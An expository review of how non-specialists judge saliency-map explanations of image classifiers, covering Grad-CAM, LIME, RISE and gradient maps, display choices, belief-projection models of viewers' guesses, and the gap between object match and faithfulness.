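# How reliably non-specialists evaluate saliency-map explanations of image classifiers

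## What does a saliency map show, and what can a person judge about it?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "husky" or "acoustic guitar". The classifiers in most studies of explanations are convolutional neural networks, which pass the picture through a stack of layers. Each layer slides small filters over the previous layer's output. Early layers respond to edges and colours, and later ones to larger patterns such as parts of objects. One widely used example is ResNet-50, a fifty-layer network from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* by He, Zhang and colleagues (2015). It takes a 224-by-224-pixel image and returns 1,000 scores, one for each category in the ImageNet collection of photographs. A last step, softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

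A saliency map is an array of scores, one per pixel or region, meant to show how much each part of an image contributed to the classifier's output, which the output itself doesn't show. People almost always see the map as an overlay, drawn over the image as a heatmap, contour lines, blur or mask. Researchers often show overlays to people with no training in machine learning and treat their judgments as evidence about the method that produced the map. But much of what those people see comes from the method and the way the map is drawn, and would look much the same whatever the classifier had done.

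### Four ways to compute a map

The oldest of the four methods uses derivatives. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts with a simple classifier whose score is a weighted sum of pixel values, so the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A real network is much more complicated, but for small changes to a given image it behaves roughly like a weighted sum. Each pixel's weight is then the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel, which is the rate at which the score changes as the pixel's value changes. To get the derivatives, one runs the image through the network, picks a class, and works backwards through the layers once. A colour image yields three derivatives per pixel, for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the one with the largest absolute value.

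A saliency map made from derivatives has the same resolution as the image, but it is usually speckled with visual noise, high and low scores scattered in no shape a viewer recognises. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) described the match between such maps and the regions a human would pick out as rough at best, and left open whether the speckle reflects how the network classifies. They also noted that a derivative measures the effect of a tiny change in a pixel, so a feature can matter a great deal and still have a derivative near zero because the score has already levelled off.

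The way a network is trained also affects how its saliency maps look. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, trained networks of one design on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, once in the ordinary way and once on images altered to provoke mistakes. Training on altered images concentrated the gradient maps on fewer pixels. The maps' Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels score alike and approaches 1 when a few pixels hold nearly all of the total score, was 0.68, compared with 0.49 after ordinary training. Accuracy on ordinary images was lower, at 80.5 per cent compared with 90.9 per cent.

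A variant called guided backpropagation discards negative values on the way back through the layers. Its maps highlight mostly edges, so they look like outline drawings (Kares, Speith and colleagues, *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, 2025).

Grad-CAM, from *Grad-CAM* by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), works with the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. The output of that layer is a set of feature maps, small grids of numbers, each recording how strongly one filter responds at each place. The method takes the derivative of the class score with respect to every cell of a feature map and averages these over the grid, which gives one weight per feature map. It then adds up the feature maps according to their weights and sets every negative total to zero. In symbols, for class $c$ with score $y^c$, feature maps $A^k$ and $Z$ cells in the grid:

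$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches the method in these steps. Because the method sets negative values to zero, viewers see a region that counted against the class in the same colour as a region that made no difference. Selvaraju and colleagues defended this step partly by arguing that the maps located objects less well without it, so the method's design already favours maps that highlight the object.

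LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*) needs no access to the inside of the classifier. It first cuts the image into super-pixels, which are patches of adjoining, similar-looking pixels. It then makes many copies of the image, each with a random selection of patches greyed out, and records the classifier's score for each copy. It fits a weighted sum to these scores, with one weight per patch, and gives copies closer to the original more influence on the fit. If the score for "dog" drops whenever the patch with the ear is grey, that patch gets a large positive weight. The viewer sees only the patches with the highest weights, up to ten in the paper's image example, and grey everywhere else.

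The result looks like a paper cut-out, and its crisp edges come from the program that divided the image into patches, which runs without the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues also note that no selection of patches can explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Their best-known example is a picture that a network labelled electric guitar, acoustic guitar and Labrador, and the patches for each label look sensible. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reprints it with a warning that plausible results should not be mistaken for an evaluation of soundness.

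RISE also hides parts of the image, but at random and without regard to its content. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells, switch each cell on or off with equal probability, enlarge the grid smoothly to a little more than the size of the image, and crop it at a random offset. They lay the grid over the image so that the "off" parts go dark, and note the classifier's probability $f$ for the class. After $N$ rounds (4,000 for a network called VGG-16, 8,000 for ResNet-50) the score of pixel $\lambda$ is the average of the grids $M_i$ at that pixel, each weighted by the probability it produced:

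$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes a pixel's score in a RISE map as the classifier's average output when that pixel stays visible, apart from the effect of softening the grids. The map looks smooth because it is a sum of these soft grids. A few thousand grids are a tiny sample of all possible ones, and Petsiuk and colleagues show cases where this leaves blotches in the background. More grids would reduce the blotches but add little detail, because, as *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) points out, the size of the cells and the steps by which they shift limit how fine the map can be.

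### Forty-nine scores for fifty thousand pixels

A map's mask resolution is the smallest region to which it can give its own score. In Grad-CAM, the network's architecture determines this resolution. ResNet-50 halves the width and height of its grid five times, from 224 to 7, so a Grad-CAM map from the last layer has 49 scores for an image of 50,176 pixels. Belharbi, Sarraf and colleagues (2021) calculate in *F-CAM* that each score represents a patch of 32 by 32 pixels. The patch marks the grid cell's position in the image, but the network computes the cell's value from a considerably wider area. A bird's beak that is 20 pixels long is too small to have its own score.

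Viewers don't see the 49 squares, though, because the software enlarges the grid by interpolation, filling in the pixels between cell centres with intermediate values. Suppose a cell has a score of 1.0, its neighbour to the right has 0.2, and their centres are 32 pixels apart. The enlarged map has the value 0.6 halfway between them and 0.5 exactly 20 pixels from the first centre. With the same scores, it would reach 0.5 at that point wherever the dog's flank ended, and even if the image contained no dog. Belharbi and colleagues observe that interpolation takes no account of colour, texture or shape, and so produces blobs with inaccurate boundaries.

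A red halo that spills from the dog onto the grass is poor evidence that the classifier used the grass. It also leaves the viewer unsure where the highlighted region ends or which object it belongs to (boundary ambiguity). VGG-16's last grid is 14 by 14, which gives patches of 16 pixels a side and a tighter halo, so differences between its Grad-CAM overlays and those of a network with a coarser grid partly reflect grid size.

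### From scores to picture

A saliency map's raw scores are numbers, and someone has to choose how to turn them into colours. Smilkov and colleagues found this choice "surprisingly nuanced", with a large effect on the impression a map makes. They got clearer maps of ImageNet photographs by ignoring whether scores were positive or negative, but for white digits on black the sign carries information. A few pixels in a gradient map can also score so far above the rest that the whole picture comes out almost black, and the usual remedy is to cap all scores at the 99th percentile. Some methods multiply the map by the image, which sharpens it, but partly by adding edges from the photograph. If black has the value zero, this multiplication prevents a black ball on a white background from being highlighted, however much the classifier depended on it.

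The person drawing the map then scales the scores to a range from 0 to 1 and chooses the colours. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, describe this step using a lower and an upper limit. Scores up to the lower limit get the darkest colour, scores above the upper limit get the brightest, and scores in between get intermediate shades. A score of 0.4 falls a little below the middle of the colour scale if the limits are 0 and 1, but at the very top if they are 0.1 and 0.4. If the two limits are equal, the heatmap becomes a mask, a two-valued map that keeps the regions above a threshold chosen by the person drawing it and hides or dims the rest.

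Scaling can also make a weak map look as strong as a great one. If one map's highest score is 8 and another's is 0.08, dividing each map by its own maximum, as plotting code commonly does, makes both peak at 1 and appear in the same red. In a RISE map, a pixel that makes no difference gets the average score of all the masked runs, which is well above zero if the classifier is fairly confident throughout. If that average is 0.30 and the highest-scoring pixel reaches 0.33, stretching the map from its lowest to its highest score turns a 10% difference into the full range from blue to red.

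Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog, too slightly for anyone to notice, until VGG-16 gave the label "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and the probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to about $10^{-20}$. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still marked the dog, which they interpreted as robustness. This can happen because Grad-CAM starts from the score before softmax, which can stay sizeable while the probability collapses. But a viewer who gets only the overlay cannot tell that the network gave "boxer" almost no probability. The map's highest value before rescaling does hold some information of this kind. In a test of how well maps point at objects, the same team had the method reject a label whenever that value fell below a threshold. A person looking at a rescaled heatmap cannot apply such a threshold because the original value isn't shown.

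### Match, faithfulness and usefulness

A person can get three quite different questions about an overlay, and studies do not always keep them apart.

A person can judge object match, which is how well the highlighted region coincides with the object they expect. Some papers call this alignment or plausibility. Zhao and colleagues tested it directly with Grad-CAM maps from a ResNet-50. Participants judged whether the salient regions largely covered the object, largely stayed within it, and included its most characteristic parts, all of which they could do from the picture alone. Zhao and colleagues chose this task to keep people's expectations about the model from influencing their judgements. However, they asked participants whether a visualisation "faithfully" captures the object, and that word has another meaning in this field.

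Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the classifier used, whether or not the map looks sensible. Testing it requires running the classifier again. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 images in turn, measured how much the class score changed, and compared the resulting ranking of patches with the map's ranking. The correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, both far from the perfect agreement that a score of 1 would indicate. Petsiuk and colleagues black out pixels in order of saliency and measure how fast the class probability falls. Such tests have faults, since images with missing pixels are unusual inputs. If pixels are added to a blank canvas in an oval patch, for example, the network may well classify the image as a balloon. But these tests do measure the classifier's response, which a viewer who has only the overlay must guess.

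A map's usefulness is how much it improves a person's performance on a stated task. Kares and colleagues showed people three images of a class with their maps, then asked what percentage of images in that class a ResNet-50 gets right, and which of six further images it would classify correctly. These questions have correct answers, so the researchers could score the responses without first deciding what a good map looks like. A faithful map may still not improve performance if nobody can read it. Selvaraju and colleagues remark that a fully faithful explanation would be a description of the entire network, which would not help anyone.

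Object match and faithfulness differ most clearly when the classifier is bad. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image. A faithful map of this classifier has to highlight the snow rather than the animal, so it fails on object match. The researchers showed the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten trusted the classifier before seeing the maps and 3 did afterwards, while the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

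Selvaraju and colleagues give a less artificial example. They trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, in which 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. After the team added female doctors and male nurses to the training pictures, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82 to 90 per cent. A rater who marked down the first maps for missing the stethoscope would have penalised Grad-CAM for correctly showing that the model relied on faces and hairstyles.

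A viewer cannot tell from the overlay alone whether the map reflects what the classifier learned. Highlighted snow may mean an accurate map of a classifier that learned snow, or a poor map of one that learned wolves. A highlighted wolf is just as ambiguous but less likely to arouse suspicion. Petsiuk and colleagues concluded that human judgement is unfit for testing whether a map shows the true cause of a decision. They reasoned that a network may detect cows by the grass or cars by the road, and that a viewer who compares the map with the outline of the cow or car would then mark it down for correctly showing this. That seems right for ratings based on the picture alone. The objection does not apply to the husky experiment, because the researchers had planted the snow cue and knew what the classifier relied on.

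Study instructions often resolve this ambiguity for participants. Kares and colleagues told participants that a classifier is probably working well if the highlights fall on an animal's distinctive features. They also asked a comprehension question about what a highlighted background suggests, and the correct answer was that the classifier is performing badly. People given these instructions assume that the map is faithful and judge the classifier by how well the highlights match the object, which is sensible if the map is faithful. Before discussing computers, the introductory text also described a saliency map as showing what is "most likely to catch your attention", an older sense of the term that concerns human vision.

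### Who judges, and what their verdicts measure

Here, a non-specialist is anyone without training in machine learning, even an expert on the pictured objects, such as a radiologist. Many studies recruit crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks through websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Selvaraju and colleagues asked 43 Mechanical Turk workers to name the category a map depicted and 54 to judge which of two networks seemed more reliable. Researchers use crowdworkers partly for convenience. They can get many judgements per image within days, and Zhao and colleagues paid 10 dollars for about an hour of work. Zhao and colleagues also argue that people of diverse backgrounds should judge explanations because explanations are mainly for such users.

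How far that holds depends on the task. Ribeiro and colleagues used Mechanical Turk workers for their text experiments, where common knowledge about religion was enough to spot irrelevant words, but used graduate students for the husky images because that task required some grasp of spurious correlation. Samples described as lay people also vary. Zhao and colleagues had 90 participants, of whom 41 were college students and the rest had at least an undergraduate degree. Kares and colleagues recruited graduates in information and communication technology, about half of whom had some experience with saliency maps, so they barely meet the definition of non-specialists, if at all.

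The value of such verdicts depends on their reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result across raters, images or occasions. In early trials, Zhao and colleagues showed one visualisation at a time and found that answers varied widely and depended heavily on the order, so they switched to showing nine versions side by side. Validity is whether a measurement captures what it is taken to capture. If fifty crowdworkers see the snow map and all call it bad, their verdict is highly reliable. It is also valid as a measure of object match, but it is wrong as a measure of faithfulness.

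## What do people compare a saliency map with when they judge it?

In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) propose that people compare a saliency map with the one they would have drawn themselves to explain the label. In their account, people start by expecting the classifier to choose the same label they would. They change their minds if the saliency map looks more like the one they would draw for a different label. The theory's formula has predicted fairly well which label people think a classifier chose, but it has been less successful at predicting how they rate a map's quality.

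### Belief projection

Belief projection is the habit of assuming that an unfamiliar agent shares one's own beliefs. Psychologists had already found it in people's guesses about other people. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) looked for it in guesses about a classifier. They told 631 Mechanical Turk workers that a robot had learned to classify images but sometimes made mistakes. Each worker saw 150 photographs and guessed, without feedback, which of two labels the robot had chosen for each. One of the two labels was always the true one. The robot was a ResNet-50 with a modified last layer, and it had classified 50 of the photographs correctly and 100 incorrectly.

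The experiment varied labels, examples and maps across 15 conditions. The labels were either real names, such as "barn" and "flagpole", or "Category A" and "Category B". Some workers saw no example photographs, and others saw two from each category. The team rated examples as helpful if they led a computer model of the viewer to the robot's answer. Some workers saw only helpful examples, and others saw an even spread from unhelpful to helpful. Workers also saw either no saliency map, a colour heatmap, or a version of the photograph with the unimportant parts blurred. The maps came from a variant of RISE with 1,000 random masks. Of the 18 possible combinations, the team left out the three with anonymous labels and no examples, in which workers could only have guessed.

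The study mainly compared 76 workers who saw only the photograph and the real labels with 66 who also saw helpful examples and maps. The last column of the table describes an imaginary viewer who always knows the true label and always expects the robot to choose it.

| | No explanation | Examples and maps | Pure belief projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the classifier | 49.8% | 55.0% | 33% |
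| Classifier's errors predicted | 32.5% | 44.0% | 0% |
| Classifier's correct answers predicted | 85.3% | 78.9% | 100% |

Workers who saw no explanation answered more like this imaginary viewer than like someone guessing at random or someone who knew the classifier perfectly. Explanations made their answers less like the imaginary viewer's, but the workers also did somewhat worse on the photographs the classifier had got right.

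The five-point gain in overall agreement depends heavily on the share of photographs the robot got wrong, which was 67% in this experiment. Explanations raised agreement by 11.4 points on errors and lowered it by 6.4 points on correct answers. At these rates, they would reduce overall agreement for any classifier that errs on fewer than about 36% of images. The explanations mostly made workers more likely to predict an error on any photograph, and did not make them much better at telling errors from correct answers. Without an explanation, the odds that a worker predicted an error were 2.8 times as high for photographs the robot had got wrong as for those it had got right. With examples and maps, they were 2.9 times as high.

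The maps seem to have caused this. Across all conditions, they raised agreement with the robot when it was wrong and lowered it when it was right, while examples had no significant effect on either. Helpful examples did better than the others, but the difference was significant only when the robot was right.

Yang and colleagues found further evidence of projection when they compared familiar and unfamiliar categories. Seven raters marked each pair of labels as familiar if they thought they could match the labels to the pictures. On familiar pairs, workers predicted more of the robot's correct answers but fewer of its errors, and maps weakened both tendencies. This pattern would be expected if people assume that the robot finds easy what they find easy, but also if they simply assume that it is accurate, since they can pick the true label only if they know it. The experiment can't separate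 these explanations because the team used the true label as a stand-in for each worker's own answer.

Separating them requires pictures that people and the machine both label "wrongly". *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) comes close, using pictures that provoke mistakes in a network. Some participants guessed the machine's label, while others answered "What is this?" from a list of 48 labels. Both groups agreed with the machine more often than chance, as did 90% of the individuals who were labelling for themselves. This fits belief projection, since people's guesses about the machine resembled what they would have called the picture themselves. However, the two groups may have done better than chance for different reasons.

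### The formula, with a worked case

Suppose a person sees an image $x$ with a saliency map $e$ and has to say how likely it is that the classifier chose label $c$. Yang and colleagues use Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence comes in:

$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}$$

Belief projection enters the formula through the prior, $P(c \mid x)$, which is what the person expects before seeing the map. The likelihood, $p(e \mid c, x)$, is the probability that the person would have produced this map as their own explanation of label $c$. The denominator adds up the product of prior and likelihood for every label on offer, so that the probabilities sum to one.

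The likelihood depends on the similarity $s_c$ between the map on the screen and $e^P_c$, the map the person would draw for label $c$:

$$p(e \mid c, x) = \lambda \exp\big[-\lambda(1 - s_c)\big], \qquad s_c = \frac{\sum_i e_i\, e^P_{c,i}}{\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (e^P_{c,i})^2}}$$

Here $i$ runs over the pixels. The similarity is 1 if the two maps have the same pattern and 0 if they have no highlighted pixel in common, and doubling every score in a map doesn't change it. The number $\lambda$, the only quantity the researchers fit to people's answers, sets how steeply the likelihood falls as the maps become less alike. The exponential curve comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who showed that people apply what they know about one thing to another less as the two become more different, and that this decline is roughly exponential.

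Take a photograph of a barn with a weathervane on its roof, and divide it into only three regions: walls, weathervane and sky. For "barn" a person would mark the walls, which gives the map (1, 0, 0). For "flagpole" they would mark the weathervane, (0, 1, 0). The saliency map on the screen is (0.5, 1, 0). Its similarity is 0.45 to the barn map and 0.89 to the flagpole map. With $\lambda = 4$, a value picked for illustration, the likelihoods are 0.44 for "barn" and 2.62 for "flagpole". Before seeing the map the person was 80% sure that the classifier had said "barn". Afterwards the probability of "flagpole" is

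$$\frac{2.62 \times 0.2}{2.62 \times 0.2 + 0.44 \times 0.8} \approx 0.60,$$

up from 0.20. With $\lambda = 1$ the same map would raise it only to 0.28.

When there are two labels, the similarities affect the result only through the difference between them. A map that highlights just the sky, (0, 0, 1), has a similarity of zero to both of the person's own maps, so the formula leaves the probability of "flagpole" at 0.20. Many people would conclude from a highlighted sky that something had gone wrong, but the formula doesn't account for that reaction.

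### How well the formula predicts people's guesses

Yang and colleagues tested the formula by taking each of its inputs from a different group of people. They used 89 photographs, of which a ResNet-50 had labelled 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. One group of 41 people guessed which of two labels the classifier had chosen, without seeing a saliency map. This group picked the true label 73% of the time, and its average answers served as the prior. Two other groups drew on the photographs, 65 people for the true label and 72 for the other one, and the average of each group's drawings served as the viewer's "own map". Another 46 people guessed the classifier's choice with a saliency map, and the test was whether the formula could predict their answers.

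The formula predicted agreement with the classifier quite well, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual agreement across images, where 1 would mean that it put all the images in the right order. But this overstates the role of comparison with one's own map, because part of the formula's success comes from the prior, which already consists of other people's answers about the same photographs. The team therefore compared the full formula with reduced versions, fitting $\lambda$ on 88 images and predicting the remaining one, for each image in turn. The full formula's squared error was 0.014 smaller than that of the prior alone (95% interval 0.004 to 0.024), but only 0.005 smaller than that of a version that adds up the differences between two maps pixel by pixel. A third version, which replaced the falling exponential with a curve symmetric around a similarity of one half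 so that very similar and very dissimilar maps counted the same, did about as badly as ignoring the map.

The maps improved agreement by 8 percentage points on average but reduced it on 33 of the 89 images, where the formula still tracked people's answers. The formula also reproduced the broad pattern of the 2021 experiment. Agreement on the classifier's errors rose from about 33% without a map to 47% with one, while agreement on its correct answers fell from 86% to 83%.

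The comparison leaves out a model that combines the prior with a fixed increase in suspicion. Such a model might also have beaten the prior alone, because a map may just make people somewhat more suspicious of the classifier, whatever it highlights, as the 2021 results suggest. But there is reason to doubt that this would explain everything. In the 2022 data, when people saw no map, the odds that they predicted an error were about 3.0 times as high on actual errors as on correct answers. When they saw a map, the odds were about 4.3 times as high, so these viewers did get something from the particular map they saw.

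The "own map" is also less personal than its name suggests. The researchers dropped 95 of the 160 people who drew for the true label because their drawings differed too much from the average. This rule is reasonable, since a pilot had shown that inattentive people's drawings differ in this way, but it also removes attentive people who saw the picture differently. A stricter rule, which the researchers had preregistered, gave the same correlation. People do differ in how they explain a picture. In *Individual differences in explanation strategies for image classification*, people who looked around more put more visual information into their explanations, while those with a narrower focus put in more concepts. An average drawing may not resemble the map of either group.

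### A heatmap, a blur and the same answers

The formula compares arrays of scores, regardless of how they are drawn. If it is right, two overlays made from the same map should lead viewers to the same guess, provided they can read the highlighted regions equally well in both. The 2021 experiment can be used to check this, because 209 of its workers saw colour heatmaps and 203 saw blur displays. Yang and colleagues had introduced the blur because a heatmap's colours can clash with the photograph's, and because a heatmap leaves unimportant regions visible, which can distract viewers.

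The heatmap and the blur did not differ significantly in their effects. Compared with no map, both raised agreement with the robot when it was wrong by 0.43 in log-odds, where 0.4 is about ten percentage points when agreement is near 50%. When the robot was right, the heatmap lowered agreement by 0.62 and the blur by 0.49.

Differences of the observed size could easily arise by chance, so a result like this doesn't prove that the two displays are equivalent. To show equivalence, researchers have to decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. The published standard errors allow a rough check. On errors, the difference could be two or three percentage points at most, so the two displays were close for that half of the task. On correct answers, the heatmap could still be worse by about five points.

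Even the firmer half covers only a narrow case. Both displays used the same smooth maps, so we learn little about speckled maps or masks with hard edges. The blur may also have helped on some photographs and hurt on others, which an average would not show. The workers also only chose between two labels, and someone could pick "flagpole" from either picture but still think one explains the choice much better. Zhao and colleagues asked about object match instead and found that the drawing style affected people's judgements.

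### From guesses to ratings

Most evaluations ask people to rate how good a map is rather than guess a label. If people do this by comparing the map with the one they would draw, maps closer to what people draw should get higher ratings. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, collected the data to check this. For each photograph, ten Mechanical Turk workers circled the areas that best explained the object in it. The researchers overlaid the ten drawings so that areas circled by more people, such as a cat's face, scored higher than areas circled by fewer, such as its flank. They then removed everything outside the object's outline.

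The researchers computed Grad-CAM maps for 100 photographs of cats and dogs with VGG-19. Another 200 workers rated from 1 to 10 "how good" the AI was at explaining the object. The ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with closeness to the human drawings and 0.27 with closeness to a plain outline of the animal. So people seem to want a map to highlight the parts they consider important, not just any part of the animal. But closeness to the drawings accounts for only about 18% of the variation in ratings. Some of the rest may be due to the study's design, since the drawings came from other people and not from the raters themselves.

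The raters were also lenient. None of them gave any map less than 3, although several maps scored below 0.3 out of 1 on both benchmarks. These maps mostly highlighted only one animal in a photograph that contained more than one. A rater who would have circled both dogs in a photograph should object to a map that highlights only one, unless the map drew their attention to that dog and they never thought about the other.

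Mohseni and colleagues also noticed that raters punished a map more for missing part of the animal than for highlighting background, and called this a bias. The 2022 formula predicts the same asymmetry. If a person would mark two equal patches of a cat, a map with only one of them has a similarity of 0.71 to the person's marking, while a map with both plus an equal patch of carpet has 0.82. Cosine similarity always falls more for a missing area than for an extra one of the same size, so the asymmetry is no evidence against the comparison account.

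Raters gave LIME maps lower ratings than a different group had given Grad-CAM maps of the same photographs and classifier, and closeness to the human drawings did not account for the difference. The team suspected that the chunky look of LIME's patches lowered the ratings. If so, raters were not judging the maps only by which regions they highlighted.

In Schneider's *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History* (2026), participants compared saliency maps with regions they had marked themselves. The 33 participants were students at two German universities. Most were not experts in art history, and about 62% reported only basic knowledge, such as from an introductory course. The model was CLIP, which scores how well a picture fits a phrase. Participants looked at seven artworks, each with two phrases such as "snake" or "Virgin Mary", and marked the regions that mattered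 for each phrase. They then ranked seven saliency maps by how well they reflected the marked regions.

Participants ranked maps from CLIP Surgery, LeGrad and ScoreCAM highest, and maps from Grad-CAM and two methods derived from it lowest. How far they agreed depended on the phrase. Schneider measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. It was 0.83 for the flowers in a Monet and 0.71 for the snake in Franz von Stuck's *Adam and Eve*, but low for "lustful" and for the Sphinx in a painting by Ingres. The comparison account predicts this if people would mark much the same area for the snake but different areas for "lustful". However, the instructions told participants to compare the maps with their own markings. The study shows that people can do this fairly consistently when the target is clear, but not whether they do it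 unprompted.

A person's own map can also be wrong. Botticelli's *Lamentation* has three similar-looking women around the dead Christ, and participants often marked the other two as the Virgin Mary as well. A map that correctly picked out only the Virgin would have looked incomplete to those participants.

### What would count against the account

The idea that people compare a saliency map with the one they would have drawn themselves can explain findings that seem to conflict. In the 2021 experiment, maps made people more inclined to expect errors. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of 68 user studies, reports a tendency in the other direction, with maps leading people to think the AI was right when it was wrong or uncertain. If a classifier mistakes a wolf for a husky and the map highlights the animal's face, viewers see roughly what they would have drawn for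 "husky" and have no reason to object. If the classifier's label is "barn" and the map highlights a weathervane, viewers become suspicious of the label. But because the idea can explain both outcomes, they support it only if it predicts in advance which images will produce which. The 2022 test did this for 89 photographs and one kind of map. Nobody has done it for the studies in the review.

Maps that resemble neither of the viewer's own could provide clearer evidence against the formula, which implies that highlighting a patch of sky would not change people's guesses. If such maps reliably made people expect an error, viewers would be applying a rule about what counts as sensible evidence as well as comparing two drawings. Yang and colleagues themselves suggested in 2021 that maps work partly by exposing features that represent neither category. Kares and colleagues taught their participants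 to treat a highlighted background as a bad sign, so anyone who followed that instruction would depart from the formula.

*From Scene to Object* (2026) raises the question of what a person's "own map" represents. In the study, 20 people looked at heatmaps of where a driver was looking, half of them real recordings and half computed by a model, and decided whether each came from a human. They accepted only 55.9% of the real ones and found the computed ones more plausible. If people compared a map with where human eyes go, the real recordings should have done better. It seems more likely that they compared it with their idea of where a sensible driver should look, which is also closer to what people draw when asked for their own map. The result does not refute the account, but it means that researchers can't replace the drawings with eye-tracking data and expect the same predictions.

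### Object match under another name?

If people judge a saliency map by how closely it matches the one they would have drawn, their verdict may not reflect how faithful the map is to the classifier, because they can draw their own without knowing anything about the classifier. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes this objection to all measures that score an explanation against prior knowledge, because that knowledge is independent of the model.

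In the 2022 experiment, the viewer's own map for the true label is practically an outline of the object. The instructions were to "enclose" the named category, so people outlined a barn rather than explaining anything. For the other label, they instead marked the regions they believed the robot had attended to. Mohseni and colleagues went further and deleted every mark outside the object. They say that their benchmark is not meant to measure how faithful a method is to the model. A benchmark like this always counts highlighting the snow behind the husky as a mistake, even if the classifier relied on it.

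The objection matters more because image classifiers often don't use the same features as people, as *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023) reports. Maps of where people looked while classifying or explaining an image were less faithful to the classifiers than Grad-CAM maps were. The paper's hypothesis was therefore that building human attention into an explanation method might make its maps more plausible without making them more faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) describes an extreme case from language processing, in which a program learns from human-written explanations to write convincing ones for a model's decisions. These explanations need not have anything to do with how the model decided. A saliency method tuned to reproduce people's drawings would have the same problem, and by the account above,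 people would probably like its maps.

The low correlation in the cat and dog ratings and LIME's poor results suggest that lay verdicts depend on more than object match. In a guessing task, the comparison can also tell people something about the classifier. People who see a highlighted weathervane and answer "flagpole" have used the mismatch with the map they would expect for a barn to infer what the classifier did, which is sensible as long as the saliency map is faithful.

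The map people would draw themselves can also change as they learn about the classifier. Someone who has heard that all the wolves in the training photographs stood in snow may well include the snow when asked what led the classifier to label an image "wolf". A saliency map that highlights the snow would then match their own, and they would call it a good explanation, although neither the saliency map nor the classifier had changed.

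## Do unclear boundaries and the way a map is drawn change people's verdicts?

To compare a saliency map with the one they would have drawn, people first have to decide which region the map highlights. A Grad-CAM heatmap fades out gradually, so one viewer may count only the red centre while another includes the yellow fringe around it. A mask has a hard edge, so viewers don't have to decide where the region ends, but the edge's position depends on the threshold chosen by the person who drew it. If people's verdicts change with that threshold, or with the choice between a mask and a heatmap, people are partly judging how the map was drawn.

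### Too much or too little

Researchers usually measure object match by turning the map into a mask and laying it over an outline of the object. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, compute three numbers from the two regions. If $G$ is the set of pixels inside the outline, $S$ is the set of pixels in the mask, and vertical bars stand for the number of pixels in a set, these are:

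$$\text{object coverage} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{saliency coverage} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|S|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G \cup S|}$$

Object coverage, which Boggust and colleagues call ground truth coverage, is the share of the object that the map marks. Saliency coverage is the share of the marked pixels that lie on the object. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area shared by the object and the marked region, divided by the total area they cover together.

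Suppose a small dog takes up 400 pixels of a photograph, and someone makes two masks from the photograph's saliency map, one with a low threshold and one with a high threshold.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels marked | 1,800 | 100 |
| Marked pixels on the dog | 380 | 90 |
| Object coverage | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Saliency coverage | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| IoU | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The first mask covers nearly the whole dog and 1,420 pixels of background. The second misses most of the dog but includes hardly any background. Their IoU is almost the same because the two coverages count equally in it:

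$$\frac{1}{\text{IoU}} = \frac{1}{\text{object coverage}} + \frac{1}{\text{saliency coverage}} - 1$$

Swapping the two coverages leaves the IoU unchanged. The equation also means that IoU can never be higher than the lower of the two.

Both masks came from one saliency map, so whether the map marks too much or too little depends on the threshold, which has no standard value. For maps made from derivatives, Boggust and colleagues mark every pixel that scores more than one standard deviation above the map's mean. For LIME, they mark the five highest-scoring patches. Zhao and colleagues set the threshold halfway between a map's lowest and highest scores. *Saliency-Bench* (2023) argues that results are harder to reproduce because saliency maps are continuous while human annotations are usually all-or-nothing.

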